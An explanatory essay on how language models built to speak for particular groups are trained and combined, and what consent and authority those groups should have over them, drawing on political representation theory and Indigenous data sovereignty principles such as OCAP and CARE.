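# Community consent and control over AI models that speak for a group

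## How models of particular groups are built and used

Some developers build language models to express the views, values or speech of one group, such as a people, a faith, a culture or a political camp. A language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece, after training on very large collections of writing. A model narrowed to one group is called a group-specific model. Some developers combine the output of several group-specific models into one answer, and such a system is called an ensemble. The dispute over community consent and control is about what say the group should have. It might supply the texts, judge the output, or have the power to forbid the model altogether.

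Developers have a good reason to build models of particular groups. Companies tune their general-purpose models to human preferences, but they usually pool many people's preferences first. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng et al., 2024) argues that a model tuned this way learns an average and handles disagreement between cultures and communities badly. Retraining the model for each neglected group is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it when the company keeps the model's internals private. Attaching a small model of the missing group from outside therefore looks like a cheap fix.

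### Fine-tuning, adapters and personas

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller body of text, adjusting the weights so that its predictions fit that text better. A model fine-tuned on a few million posts by one party's supporters will complete a sentence about a politician more or less as those supporters would.

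An adapter does a similar job without changing the original weights. In the common version, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the developer freezes a large table of weights, W, and trains two smaller tables, B and A. The model then computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they hold about 65,000 in total. The adapter is therefore a small, separate file that its holder can store, share under a licence or detach. Without it, the base model behaves as it did before.

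In persona prompting, the developer leaves the model's weights unchanged and writes an instruction, such as "As a Republican, I think", relying on whatever the model has already learned about Republicans. The developer needs no text from the group, and the instruction is the only thing that anyone could later hand over or delete.

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuning with persona prompting on the two main American parties. They sorted about a million active US Twitter users by the politicians they followed. Users who followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republicans counted as Democrats, and those who followed at least two Republicans and no Democrats counted as Republicans. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2, a small early model, for each side, using about 4.76 million of that side's tweets. To learn what a side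 thought of a public figure, they had its model complete "X is the" a thousand times and averaged the sentiment of the results.

For 30 people and groups, the fine-tuned models identified the party that rated each more warmly in a national survey 97.33% of the time. The best persona prompt, on the larger GPT-3, scored 93.33%, as did a search for tweets containing the person's surname. With only thirty items, that gap amounts to about one item. About 65% of the Republican model's completions and 70% of the Democratic model's were already in the training data. This less prominent result may matter more for consent, because it means the models were largely repeating sentences that real people had posted. The paper describes no step at which any of those people agreed to this, or even to the party label. It does acknowledge the concern that such a model could erase individual voices, and responds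 that the model is an entry point to a community and no substitute for engaging with one. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) proposes the same method for individual states, metropolitan areas and congressional districts.

### Six community models and a larger one

*Modular Pluralism* joined such models into an ensemble, a design that several later systems aim to improve on. The team started from Mistral-7B, an openly available model with seven billion weights, and trained adapters on six bodies of text: left, centre and right news, and left, centre and right Reddit discussion. They called the resulting models community LMs (language models). They also divided CultureBank, a collection of statements about cultural habits, by continent and trained a second set of models, one on each part.

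When a user asks something, each community LM generates a comment. A larger model, such as ChatGPT, then receives the comments but never the texts the community LMs were trained on. How it uses the comments depends on which of three aims applies. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) traces these aims to a roadmap that Sorensen and colleagues published in 2024.

When the aim is to show the user the range of acceptable opinion (the "Overton window"), the larger model receives all the comments and an instruction to use them in commenting on the situation, so in effect it summarises them. In one example, about taking down 4chan, an anonymous discussion board with a reputation for harassment, one community LM's comment included the point that closure could drive users to more hidden places. That point appears in the final answer, but with no sign of which community it came from. In another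 example, about putting an injured animal out of its misery, all six comments are mild and humane, and a reader would struggle to tell which one came from the right-wing news model.

The summary loses much of what the community LMs' comments say. The team used another model to check whether each comment supported at least one sentence of the final answer. On average, 51.2% did (57.7% of those from the Reddit models and 44.7% of those from the news models), although a checker of this sort can miss a loose paraphrase. An average of 33.8% of the sentences in the final answers had no support in any comment, which means that the larger model had added them itself.

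A second aim is to answer from one requested standpoint. The larger model is asked which comment best reflects a given attribute, such as a religion or level of education, and bases its answer on that comment. The pool may not include a model of the group in question. With the default six, the larger model would still have to choose among comments from American news and Reddit models when asked for a Hindu standpoint.

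The third aim is to match the spread of opinion in a population, and for this the system takes a weighted average:

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

Each dᵢ is the larger model's distribution of answers after it receives the comment from community LM i, and wᵢ is that community's weight, for instance its share of registered voters. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose a group has a weight of 0.2 and half its members support a policy, but the ensemble, relying on the group's model, estimates their support at 80%. This 30-point error raises the estimated total by 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. If support among everyone else averages 46%, the true total is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 46 = 46.8%, but the ensemble gives 52.8%, so a policy that most people do not support appears to have a majority. If the group's weight were 0.02, the same error would move the total by only 0.6 points. Anyone who compared only the total with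 a national poll would then find almost nothing wrong, so a close overall match is weak evidence that the ensemble represents smaller groups accurately.

In the experiments, the team weighted the six models equally by default. This is also a substantive choice, because three of the models come from Reddit, so Reddit's users get half of the total weight whatever their share of the population.

The team also tested the repair they had designed the system for. With the six default models, the improvement in matching survey answers was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), which is unsurprising given where the text came from. They then added the Asian model and the African model separately, and measured the result by Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of percentages agree exactly and grows as they diverge. The Asian model reduced the distance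 from survey answers in Japan and India by 5.2% on average, and the African model reduced it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. The match for other countries held steady, which suggests that the gains came from the particular model added and not just from having a seventh comment.

These gains are real but small. Distances in the paper's country tests are around 0.3, so the change is roughly 0.015 to 0.02. When the team replaced the political models with the continental ones, ChatGPT's distance from worldwide surveys rose slightly, from 0.316 to 0.322. A mixture of both sets did best, at 0.300. These results date from 2024, and developers have since replaced the large models involved, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, so the percentages should not serve as estimates of what a new system would achieve.

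### Later systems

Several successors have dropped the trained community models. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses personas instead. For each question, one model generates six personas, such as a "Public Health Steward" with a utilitarian ethic and a duty to reduce harm to the population, and a model then produces an answer for each. On the original *Modular Pluralism* test situations, with the same large model behind both systems, the personas covered 30.03% of the relevant values and the community LMs covered 22.22%. On health questions, the community LMs did worse than the large model alone for six of the seven models compared, and the personas did worse in two cases.

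Text from a community may still be useful. The coverage score only counts how many values from a prepared list appear in the answer, so a system can score well without resembling anyone in particular. A Public Health Steward also has no members who could object.

*VISPA* (2026) is further removed from actual groups. It selects values relevant to the question from a large pool and generates one answer for each value by steering the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each word. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give several perspectives unaided.

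People have also used personas in live discussions. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested a tool at a student assembly on campus sustainability. Most of the 19 delegates were already keen on the subject, and none were staff, faculty or townspeople. The tool transcribed the conversation, generated three absent stakeholders, and displayed their likely disagreements. Several of these personas were owners of small local businesses, and the delegates' list of questions for an expert panel included some about costs to such businesses. The delegates mostly liked the tool, but one feared that it could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", and Fulay and Roy advise against treating the personas as authentic representations. The paper does not mention any involvement by actual business owners.

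The move to personas affects consent in practice because it removes the need for a corpus and an adapter, which a community might be able to withhold or recall. A developer using a persona needs only a prompt, because the makers of the base model have already trained it on whatever text about the group they could find.

### Where a community could have a say

A group-specific model requires decisions about data, training, checking and release, and a community could in principle take part in each. In *Modular Pluralism*, the researchers or other researchers whose work they reused made all of these decisions.

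The six political corpora came from an earlier paper with the same lead author, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023). That paper sorted news articles using ratings of each outlet's political slant from the organisation AllSides. For left and right on Reddit, it used lists of forums that other researchers had drawn up. For the centre, it used forums that are not about politics, so the "centre" community consists of people discussing other subjects. It also used a classifier to remove hateful material, which was a sensible precaution but meant that an automated filter determined which of a camp's statements were kept to represent it.

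The cultural texts are even further removed from the people they describe. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) built *CultureBank* from English TikTok comments under hashtags such as "#cultureshock" and similar material from Reddit. A comment about Japan under that hashtag may well come from a visitor. Language models extracted the statements, grouped them and summarised each group, keeping only the dominant opinion where opinions conflicted, as instructed. The researchers discarded any group with fewer than five entries. They attached a level of agreement to each statement, and they acknowledge that people tend to post about what surprises them, so the ordinary parts of a culture are likely to be missing.

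**Training.** At this stage the developer sets the boundaries of the group. *Modular Pluralism*, for example, treated Africa as one community and Asia as another. The developer also picks the base model. When Feng, Park and colleagues trained existing models further on partisan text, most of the political shifts were small, and they concluded that a model's initial leaning is hard to alter. Even if a community supplied all the new text, its model would still inherit much of what the base model had learned elsewhere.

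In the evaluation described in the appendix to *Modular Pluralism*, five human annotators compared 100 pairs of answers and chose the one that better reflected pluralistic values. The appendix does not state what groups they belonged to, and they were not asked to judge whether, for example, conservatives would recognise the right-leaning model's comments as their own. Group members came closest to participating through the survey data, which came from people who had answered a pollster's questions for another purpose. CultureBank's evaluators found it hard to say which of two answers was more culturally aware, partly because they did not come from the culture concerned. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, allows for a stricter test, in which a model must cover the perspectives that members of a named subgroup support or validate. The version that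 requires validation could not be run without asking those members.

**Release.** Developers have made very different decisions about what to release. The project page of MIT Media Lab's *CommunityLM* offers a demonstration and links to the code and the models. Feng, Park and colleagues restricted their partisan corpora to research and did not release their most partisan models, for fear of misuse. In both cases the researchers made the choice. Release also determines who may build the model into a larger system. *Modular Pluralism* envisages that the operator of a larger model could plug in any publicly available community LM. The operator would then set the group's weight and write the instruction for the summary.

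## The difference between describing a group and speaking for it

A pollster who reports that 60% of a church's members oppose a law represents those members by describing them. A bishop who tells a parliamentary committee that the church opposes the law represents them by acting on their behalf. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* distinguishes these two senses by their logical form. Acting for others relates two parties (x represents y), while a portrayal has a third term (x represents y as z), as when someone portrays the church as frightened or generous. The pollster fails if her figure is wrong, but the bishop may have the figure right and still have no authority to speak for the church, for instance because he retired last year and the church has since chosen someone else.

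Language models have also made it easy to simulate a member of the group. A model told to answer as a member of the church can generate "I can't support this law", although no member wrote the sentence. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, describes such output as a draw from a probability distribution over responses, which depends on the identity in the prompt and on the model's training. He separates three degrees of success. Lexical mimicry reproduces a group's vocabulary and stories. Attitudinal mimicry matches the group's average survey answers. Structural reconstruction, which is much harder, would reproduce the trade-offs members make, their disagreements with one another, and the way their answers shift with the wording of a question. Neuman thinks that only structural reconstruction would justify treating a persona as a serious simulation of how people in that position reason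 about right and wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested only attitudes when they checked which party's model gave warmer answers about a politician.

### Who makes the claim

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is the usual starting point for political theorists. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, summarises Pitkin as sorting the existing views into two families. In one, a person or thing "stands for" others by resembling them, as a parliament might mirror a population, or by symbolising them, as a flag does. In the other, someone "acts for" others, and the theorist asks whether they authorised her, whether they can hold her to account, and whether she serves their interests. Pitkin gave most weight to serving people's interests in a way that responds to them.

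A developer could use this scheme to argue that a group-specific model is a likeness, like a map, and so doesn't need the group's permission. Saward objects that Pitkin treats a political likeness as information that someone merely passes on, and so overlooks the person who made it. In the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard and his advisers portrayed the public as deeply worried about immigration. They used this portrayal as part of their case that he should lead that public, and a large part of the public did not accept the portrayal.

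Saward therefore analyses representation as a claim with five parts. A maker tells an audience that a subject stands for an object, which is related to a referent. The maker and the subject can be different people, as when someone tells Western politicians that the singer Bono symbolises the needs of indebted countries. For a group-specific model, the maker is the developer or the operator who labels it, and the subject is the model. The object is the portrait its output gives of the group, say of conservatives as thrifty and devout. The referent is the actual conservatives, and the audience is whoever reads the output. Even if a program cannot itself claim to represent anyone, the people who put it forward can make that claim for it, and their claim can be false.

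Saward also holds that a representative claim is always open to dispute, since its audience can "read back" the claim and answer, in effect, "who are you to tell me what I want?" This works when a politician addresses her own voters, because the audience and the referent are the same people, but it works much less well for an ensemble. A conservative whose camp supplied one of six comments behind an answer will probably never see that answer, and the user who sees it may have no reason to object. In an essay for openDemocracy, Saward suggests asking of any such claim whether the people it concerns have a chance to make counter-claims about themselves. Most of the systems that developers have built so far do not seem to give them that chance.

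Someone can even become a representative without claiming to be one. Salkin (2024), in *Speaking for Others*, studies "informal political representatives", people or groups whom an audience treats as speaking or acting for others on public matters, although nobody elected or formally selected them. If a woman complains about her street at a city council meeting, purely for herself, and the councillors take the complaint as the neighbourhood's, they have made her its representative. Salkin describes four ways an audience can do this: it can ascribe the speaker's words to the group, treat her as a credible source on what the group wants, rely on her testimony to understand the group, or invite her to stand in for it. She is a representative only for that audience and in that context, and the audience need not realise it has made her one.

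Salkin's account gives a workable way to distinguish description, simulation and speaking for a group, because it focuses on how readers use a model's output. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on a fishing town's letters to its newspaper, and the model generates "We will not accept a smaller quota". A historian who takes the sentence as typical of the letters uses it as a description. A researcher who checks whether it predicts the town's answers in a survey is testing a simulation. An official who relies on the same sentence to write in the minutes that the town rejects the quota has treated the model as the town's voice.

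Salkin argues that informal representatives of oppressed groups have duties to consult the people they represent, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. She was writing about people and organisations. A model cannot have duties, so these would have to fall on the people who build and deploy it.

### The argument for authorisation

The case for requiring a group's permission can now be set out in three premises.

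1. *Voice*: audiences take a group-specific model as the group's voice.
2. *Effect*: when they do so, it affects the group.
3. *Entitlement*: people who are affected through a claim to speak for them are entitled to authorise or reject it.

If all three are true, the group is entitled to authorise or reject the model.

The student assembly that Fulay and Roy observed offers some evidence for the voice premise. Delegates discussed Tony, a generated business owner, as if he were a real man with a budget, and one explained that "he can't afford to care about" climate change the way students do. Another, responding to a generated facilities worker, said that people in such jobs know more about where waste occurs than the university's president does. That is true of facilities workers, but the delegate credited their knowledge to a text that no facilities worker had written. This looks like treating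 the persona as a credible source, which is on Salkin's list.

Yet people can respond to a portrayal without taking it as anyone's voice. A reader may pity a poor character in a novel without supposing that the character speaks for the poor. The delegates knew that software had produced Tony, and perhaps they were playing along. A developer can also attach a notice that the model does not speak for the group, but it is doubtful how much this would help. Townsend and Lupin discuss people whom others keep treating as a group's spokesperson, even though the group does not accept them in that role and they themselves keep disavowing it. If a person's own protests can fail to correct an audience, a written notice may well fail too. So the voice premise is true of some uses and false of others, and neither the developer's intentions nor the mere existence of the model determines which.

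The effect premise has a long history. In 1895 the educator Booker T. Washington told an audience of Black and white southerners in Atlanta that agitating for social equality was "the extremest folly", and pledged that Black Americans would patiently help with the South's problems. Salkin recounts that Governor Rufus Bullock and President Theodore Roosevelt were among those who treated him as the representative of Black Americans, although no Black electorate had chosen him. Stanford University's *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* lists the dangers of this position: the spokesperson may mischaracterise the group, put some members' interests above others', or pursue his own agenda, while the people he speaks for have little recourse. Something similar happened on a small scale in the student assembly, where delegates sometimes disagreed with personas that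 struck them as too self-interested. Fulay and Roy warn that poor personas could make participants think worse of the viewpoints they represent, so real business owners could lose sympathy because of things only a persona had said.

But a model is one portrayal among thousands, and its effect may be negligible or even good. The delegates' average empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability rose from 4.84 before the assembly to 5.53 after the session with the personas. Fulay and Roy do not credit the tool with the change, because the delegates had held other discussions by then and there was no comparison group. Saward adds that people need an identity before they can dissent from a portrayal of it, and a claim made about them can supply one. The audience and what else it hears seem to matter most. A minority will hardly notice if a student puts a model of it online and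 twelve people try it, but if a ministry uses the same model to learn what that minority thinks of its benefits, the model may shape what officials believe for years. Salkin makes the strength of a representative's duties depend partly on this "power to influence", and the effect premise needs a similar threshold.

The argument depends most on the entitlement premise, which is also its least secure. People do not usually have the right to forbid speech just because it affects them. Scholars, journalists and novelists routinely portray groups without permission, and if groups could refuse, a church could block a critical history of itself and a police force could block an exposé. The premise is meant to avoid this result by covering only claims to speak *for* a group. A historian of the church claims only to speak about it, and so does not need the church's permission.

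In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) argues that anyone who speaks for people also conveys information about them, and that anyone who describes their situation may in effect be speaking in their place. One of her cases is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote semi-fictional accounts of Native women's lives in the first person, as if she were Native. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native writers asked her to step aside because her books were disempowering for Native authors. Nobody questioned her intentions, and she agreed. A strict distinction between speaking about and speaking for would have counted Cameron as only speaking about Native women, because her books were novelistic and she held no mandate. But she wrote in the first person, and there was little room for the Native writers she was imitating, so she came closer to speaking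 for them. A persona written in the first person has the same features. Still, the writers made a request, and Cameron chose to respect it. Her case is good evidence that a group may object and deserves a hearing, but much weaker evidence that she should have needed permission before she wrote.

Silence also does harm. Alcoff recalls a distinguished theorist who was due to lecture on the politics of postmodernism but announced that, as a white man, he could not speak for feminist and postcolonial perspectives. He talked about architecture instead, and his audience was disappointed and gained nothing from his decision. A more serious example is Rigoberta Menchú, a K'iche' woman from Guatemala whose parents and brother the army tortured and murdered. She presented her life as the story of all poor Guatemalans, including 33 other Indigenous communities with their own languages and customs. Alcoff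 credits her words with helping to publicise the massacres and put pressure on the governments responsible. It is hard to see how Menchú could have first obtained permission from all 33 communities. Salkin mentions a less sympathetic group, convicted sex offenders whom California holds indefinitely in a state hospital. Elected politicians will not take up their interests, and she counts the documentary maker Louis Theroux, who interviewed them, among their informal representatives.

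Authorisation also solves less of the problem than the argument assumes. When Alcoff asks her partner to speak for her in a delivery room, he still has to interpret what she wants. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, whom Saward quotes, found a "usurpatory ventriloquism" even in delegates a group had properly authorised.

The objections do not defeat the entitlement premise, but they show that it treats two rights as one. The first is a right to reject a model, which means that members can disown it and its audience will hear them. The second is a right to authorise, which means that nobody may put the model forward until the group has agreed. Salkin holds that people can represent a group informally without its authorisation, and that this is permissible if they meet their duties to the group. However, they cannot bind it, for instance by making concessions. Unless Black Americans had authorised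 Washington, his pledge in Atlanta committed only himself. By the same reasoning, a group should be able to reject a model whenever an influential audience takes it to speak for the group, and prior authorisation becomes necessary when someone intends to use the output as the group's own decision.

Salkin makes an exception for groups that have lived under oppressors who justified their rule by saying that the group could not govern itself. She sees a strong presumption against outsiders speaking for such a group without deferring to it. An outsider can overcome the presumption only with the group's authorisation and in active conversation with its members. A right to object afterwards comes too late for such a group, because it has already suffered from outsiders speaking first and apologising later.

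### Four cases

The continental models in *Modular Pluralism* suggest a test case: an operator plugs a model labelled "African culture" into an ensemble. When a user asks for an African view of marriage, the larger model bases its answer on that model's comment, and the user takes the result as an African view. The operator has built software that ascribes words to a group, which is Salkin's first kind of treatment. Nobody could authorise the model, since no institution can agree to one account of marriage on behalf of the cultures of more than fifty countries. The better remedy is to change the label, rather than let people use it freely. Anyone could check the description "Statements about habits in African countries, from English-language social media" against the training texts, and few users would think a model with that label spoke for Africa. The operator would also have to stop presenting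 the answers as an African standpoint, because changing the label on the file doesn't help users who never see it.

In a social-science simulation, a political scientist might prompt a model to answer two hundred survey questions in the persona of a sixty-year-old Pentecostal woman, then compare its answers with those of real Pentecostal women. The voice premise is false here, because the researcher is testing whether the output resembles the group's answers and expects that it sometimes won't. Neuman calls for tests like this, in which researchers give identical dilemmas to people and matching personas and compare the spread of answers and the reasons as well as the averages. He recommends including people with conflicting loyalties, such as religious progressives, because a model that relies on a stereotype will tend to get them wrong. The researcher owes her readers honest methods, but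 she no more needs permission from Pentecostals than a pollster does. If a campaign manager then puts her results in a briefing headed "What Pentecostal women want", he turns the simulation into a spokesperson, because whether it speaks for the group depends on audience and context. The responsibility for that is mainly his.

A model made by one member without a mandate is harder to judge. A young woman from a small religious community might train an adapter on its sermons, hymns and newsletters, and publish it as the community's voice. Her membership counts for something. Jane Mansbridge asked in a 1999 article whether Black people should represent Black people and women represent women, and answered with "a contingent yes". Salkin reviews the usual reasons for preferring members: they understand the group better, audiences find them more credible, and the group trusts them more. She also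 sees drawbacks, because the work falls on members who may not want it, and others may feel excused from doing any. She adds that a group may sometimes do better with an outsider, for example when speaking publicly would expose a member to serious harm.

None of this gives the young woman a mandate. Alcoff points out that a rule allowing people to speak only for their own groups doesn't settle how to define the groups. She doubts that a white woman can speak for all women just by being one, and describes herself, half white American and half Panamanian mestiza, as a problematic member of every group she belongs to. Credibility makes the member's model more dangerous in one respect, because outsiders who would question a company's model may accept hers at once. Townsend and Lupin describe how a spokesperson can gain authorisation by taking on the role without anyone objecting. That might happen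 here, but only if the members know about the model and feel free to complain. But a community's elders might reject the model because it includes women's criticism of them, and their rejection would then be weak evidence of what the members think. The maker can avoid most of these problems by publishing the model under her own name, as one member's reading of the tradition. That would not require the community's approval, and dissenters need the freedom to publish such readings.

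The case for a group's authority is clearest when a public body asks a model instead of consulting the people concerned. Suppose a health ministry wants to close a clinic in a district where many Somali families live. Instead of holding meetings, officials put the plan to a model of Somali immigrants and record that the community's main worry is travel time. Neuman, who is otherwise hopeful about using language models in arguments about justice, rejects this practice, which he calls "technocratic ventriloquism". He argues that people have political standing as well as opinions, and that a government obliged to consult a community cannot meet that obligation by asking a model what the community would say.

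The argument from standing applies even if the model is accurate. If travel time really is the families' main worry, they have still lost the chance to question the officials, offer a bargain (close the clinic but keep the pharmacy), change their minds after hearing one another, or refuse. The ministry also fails Salkin's test for audiences. Before treating someone as a group's representative, an audience should have concluded that the person has the necessary knowledge, is willing, and has or would have the group's authorisation. The ministry might persuade itself that the model has the knowledge, but a model cannot be willing, and the ministry can hardly judge whether the families would authorise one without asking them. One silencing effect Saward warns of is that a claim to speak for people can reinforce their absence from politics, and here the purpose of using the model is to proceed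 without the families.

An official might reply that real consultations are poor because evening meetings attract the retired and the well organised, and that a carefully tested model might come closer to what most families think. That is a fair point about information, and Neuman accepts it to that extent. He would let policymakers use validated simulations to identify whom a proposal will hurt, anticipate objections and notice neglected arguments, as long as the people affected can correct the model, challenge how much weight it gets and take part in the institutions that act on it. The ministry could reasonably use its model to prepare for the meetings.

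The case is harder if the families themselves, through an association they trusted, authorised a model to answer officials' enquiries. Neuman objects to representation "without voice or accountability", and the families might keep both if they set the terms and could withdraw the model at any time. Such an arrangement could save everyone time on a question about clinic opening hours during Ramadan. But it would serve the families badly on the closure, because they would be letting a model answer in advance on the one matter where they might want to say no.

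## Indigenous data sovereignty and its extension from data to models

Indigenous peoples have developed the most detailed account of what authority a group might have over information about itself, which they call Indigenous data sovereignty. In government and business, data sovereignty usually means that a country's law applies to data stored on its territory. Brown, West and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* that the Indigenous version challenges this usage because it places data under the laws of the people they relate to. For example, the health records of a Māori tribe from New Zealand would fall under the tribe's law even if a company in Sydney stored them, whereas the usual view would place them under Australian law.

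### From a health survey to CARE

Indigenous data sovereignty began as a response to outsiders who collected information about Indigenous peoples as they saw fit. According to Brown and colleagues, universities in New Zealand have long gathered data about Māori with little thought for how to handle it or what the communities would get in return. The universities also cannot track the data, so neither they nor Māori know how much exists. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) adds that non-Indigenous governments and institutions hold most Indigenous data. It counts data as Indigenous regardless of who collected it, and includes information about a people's lands and waters, records about individual members, and knowledge about the people as a whole, such as oral histories.

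First Nations in Canada (the country's Indigenous peoples other than Inuit and Métis) wrote their own rules for information about their communities while running a national health survey. *Our History*, by the First Nations Information Governance Centre, dates the rules to a 1998 meeting of the survey's steering committee, whose members coined the acronym OCA, for ownership, control and access, and soon added a P for possession. Ownership is collective, and the Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* (2022) states that a community owns its information "in the same way that an individual owns his or her personal information". Control covers how others collect and use the information, and access covers the community's ability to obtain it wherever it is held. Possession means physically holding the data, which matters because whoever holds a file can copy it, even if an agreement forbids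 it.

Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, affirms Indigenous peoples' right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions and literatures, and their intellectual property in them. A developer who wanted to model a people's voice would look for this material. But the Declaration is not itself legally binding, and Article 31 makes states, working with Indigenous peoples, responsible for protecting the right. A people that objects to a company's model will therefore usually also need a national law, a contract or public pressure.

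Meanwhile, scientists had been drawing up standards for sharing research data. The best known, FAIR (2016), holds that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. In practice, data should have a permanent identifier, clear conditions of access, a standard format and enough documentation for a stranger to use them. As Brown and colleagues point out, FAIR does not require data to be open to all. But it has no rule on who sets the conditions of access. An archive of ceremonial songs could meet every FAIR standard, and so be easy for any AI company to find and train on, even if the singers' descendants had no say in how it was used.

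Indigenous researchers and their allies met in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018 to address this gap. They compared existing frameworks and found that the mainstream ones focused on the data, while the Indigenous ones also covered the people the data concerned and the purpose of the data. The meeting led to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019). CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics, and each principle has three clauses. The drafters meant it to work alongside FAIR, not replace it.

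### What CARE would require of a developer

Suppose a museum holds transcripts of 400 interviews that its anthropologists recorded with members of one Indigenous nation between 1960 and 1990. The museum's software team wants to train an adapter on the transcripts so that visitors can ask "a voice of the nation" questions.

Collective benefit begins with the nation's own use of the data (C1). The museum would have to hand over the transcripts and the adapter in a form the nation could work with, perhaps for its own language course. Under C2, data should support government by helping the nation plan its services and understand how other people's policies affect it. The exhibit would contribute little here, although the nation's council might learn from a log of visitors' questions what outsiders believe about its people. C3 entitles the nation to a fair share of any value the data creates.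 The museum can calculate that share if it sells tickets. The calculation is much harder if an operator later uses the adapter as one of six models in an ensemble, because nobody can say how much of the subscription income came from that one model.

The museum would have to do more to meet Authority to Control than any other part of CARE. This principle includes the people's power to determine how they are "represented and identified within data", which comes close to a say over how they are portrayed as well as over the files. Under A1, both the nation and the individuals have a right to free, prior and informed consent, meaning that they agree without pressure, in advance and knowing what will happen. Someone who talked to an anthropologist in 1970 did not agree to have the interview used to train a model, so the museum would have to ask the surviving interviewees again, and ask the nation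 too. A2 gives the nation access to data that it needs to govern itself. If an old interview describes a fishing boundary, the nation's negotiators should get the transcript, not just a chatbot's paraphrase.

A3 lets the nation lead in looking after the data and write its own protocols for them, but these protocols are harder to apply to a model than to a file. Suppose the protocol allows people to tell certain stories only in winter, or only among women. An archivist can attach that condition to a recording, but a developer cannot attach it to a story inside an adapter, because training blends the influence of every text into the same numbers. The model may then repeat the story to anyone who asks the right question. This is a realistic risk, since most of what Jiang and colleagues' party models generated was already in the training tweets. The museum would have to leave the restricted stories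 out of training, or keep them in a separate store that the software searches only for people with permission.

The clauses on responsibility require the people doing the work to publish evidence of how their use of the data supports the nation. R1 requires relationships of respect and trust as the nation defines them, so the museum cannot decide for itself whether its relations are good. R2 obliges the museum to help build skills and equipment in the community. A council with nobody who can open, test or retrain an adapter has only formal control of it. R3 calls for resources to create data grounded in the people's languages and experience. English transcripts of answers to an anthropologist's questions are a poor substitute, so the museum might have to pay for new recordings in the nation's language, on subjects the speakers choose. *CultureBank*, with its English comments from TikTok,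 would do badly under this clause.

Among the ethics principles, E1 excludes data that stigmatise Indigenous peoples or portray them in terms of what they lack, and it leaves the judgement of harm to the people themselves. Checking the interview transcripts would not be enough, because the base model has its own associations, and a model trained on fair interviews could still keep returning to alcohol and unemployment. E2 requires those in charge to correct imbalances of power and include representatives of the community, which implies that the representatives should help decide whether to build the model at all. Under E3, which concerns later uses, a record should state where the data came from, what they were for and what limits apply. The museum could attach such a record to the adapter, but only people who look at the adapter would read it. In an ensemble, the user would see neither the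 record nor the nation's name.

Carroll and colleagues hold that data governance must address all four CARE principles, so the museum could not follow only the ones it liked. Sharing ticket revenue would not make up for failing to ask. CARE still leaves many questions open. For example, it has no clause on withdrawal, so it does not specify whether the museum must delete the adapter if the nation agrees and later changes its mind. Carroll and colleagues describe the principles as high-level and call for further work on mechanisms to implement them.

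Even sympathetic researchers find the clauses demanding. In *IKTRACE*, Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) used language software to find passages about Indigenous knowledge in 417 public documents on the Canadian Arctic, about 31,000 pages, as groundwork for a future chatbot. They developed the list of subjects to look for with Inuit partners, in workshops and then in calls over nearly two years, and obtained a research licence from the Nunavut Research Institute. This meets much of what R1 and E2 require. But two professors and a doctoral student who work closely with Indigenous communities checked the sample of 105 extracted passages, and the community has yet to do its own validation. Part of the processing also ran on an outside company's extraction service, which fits poorly with possession in the OCAP sense, although the documents were already public.

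Azin's team followed OCAP and two sets of Inuit guidelines as well as CARE, an approach that the drafters of CARE now recommend. *CARE Directs Us Home*, a 2025 communiqué by members of the Global Indigenous Data Alliance from countries including New Zealand, Canada, Norway and Mexico, puts a people's own rules ahead of CARE. Where a nation has its own principles, outsiders should follow those, because this keeps them answerable to the people who hold the rights. CARE is then a minimum for all Indigenous data, and a starting point for communities that have not written their own rules. The communiqué lists many local texts, including the Karuk Tribe's research policy, principles for Sámi data in the Nordic countries, and the licence that the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media applies to its recordings. It also extends CARE to data collected in the past, so the age of the museum's tapes would not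 exempt the museum.

This makes it difficult for developers to pool data from different nations. If the museum held interviews from five nations, it would need to satisfy five sets of rules. One nation might want its language taught as widely as possible, while another might want its recordings kept at home. An "Indigenous perspectives" adapter trained on all five would have to follow the strictest rule on every point to respect them all. The museum could instead train one adapter per nation, and expense would be a weak objection because adapters are small.

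### Why a people might have authority over a trained model

All this concerns authority over the transcripts. The adapter the museum trains on them is a file of numbers in which nobody could identify a sentence, so the museum's lawyers may argue that the nation's authority does not extend to it.

Māori researchers rejected that position early. *Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty*, by Brown and colleagues, adapts the principles of Māori data sovereignty to cover algorithmic systems. Tikanga in Technology, the research team that developed the principles, summarised them in *Principles of Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (2023), which treats an algorithm as an application of data. It states that a system should come under Māori rules, laws and governance if it uses Māori data, or if it is applied to Māori people or to environments in which Māori have rights or interests.

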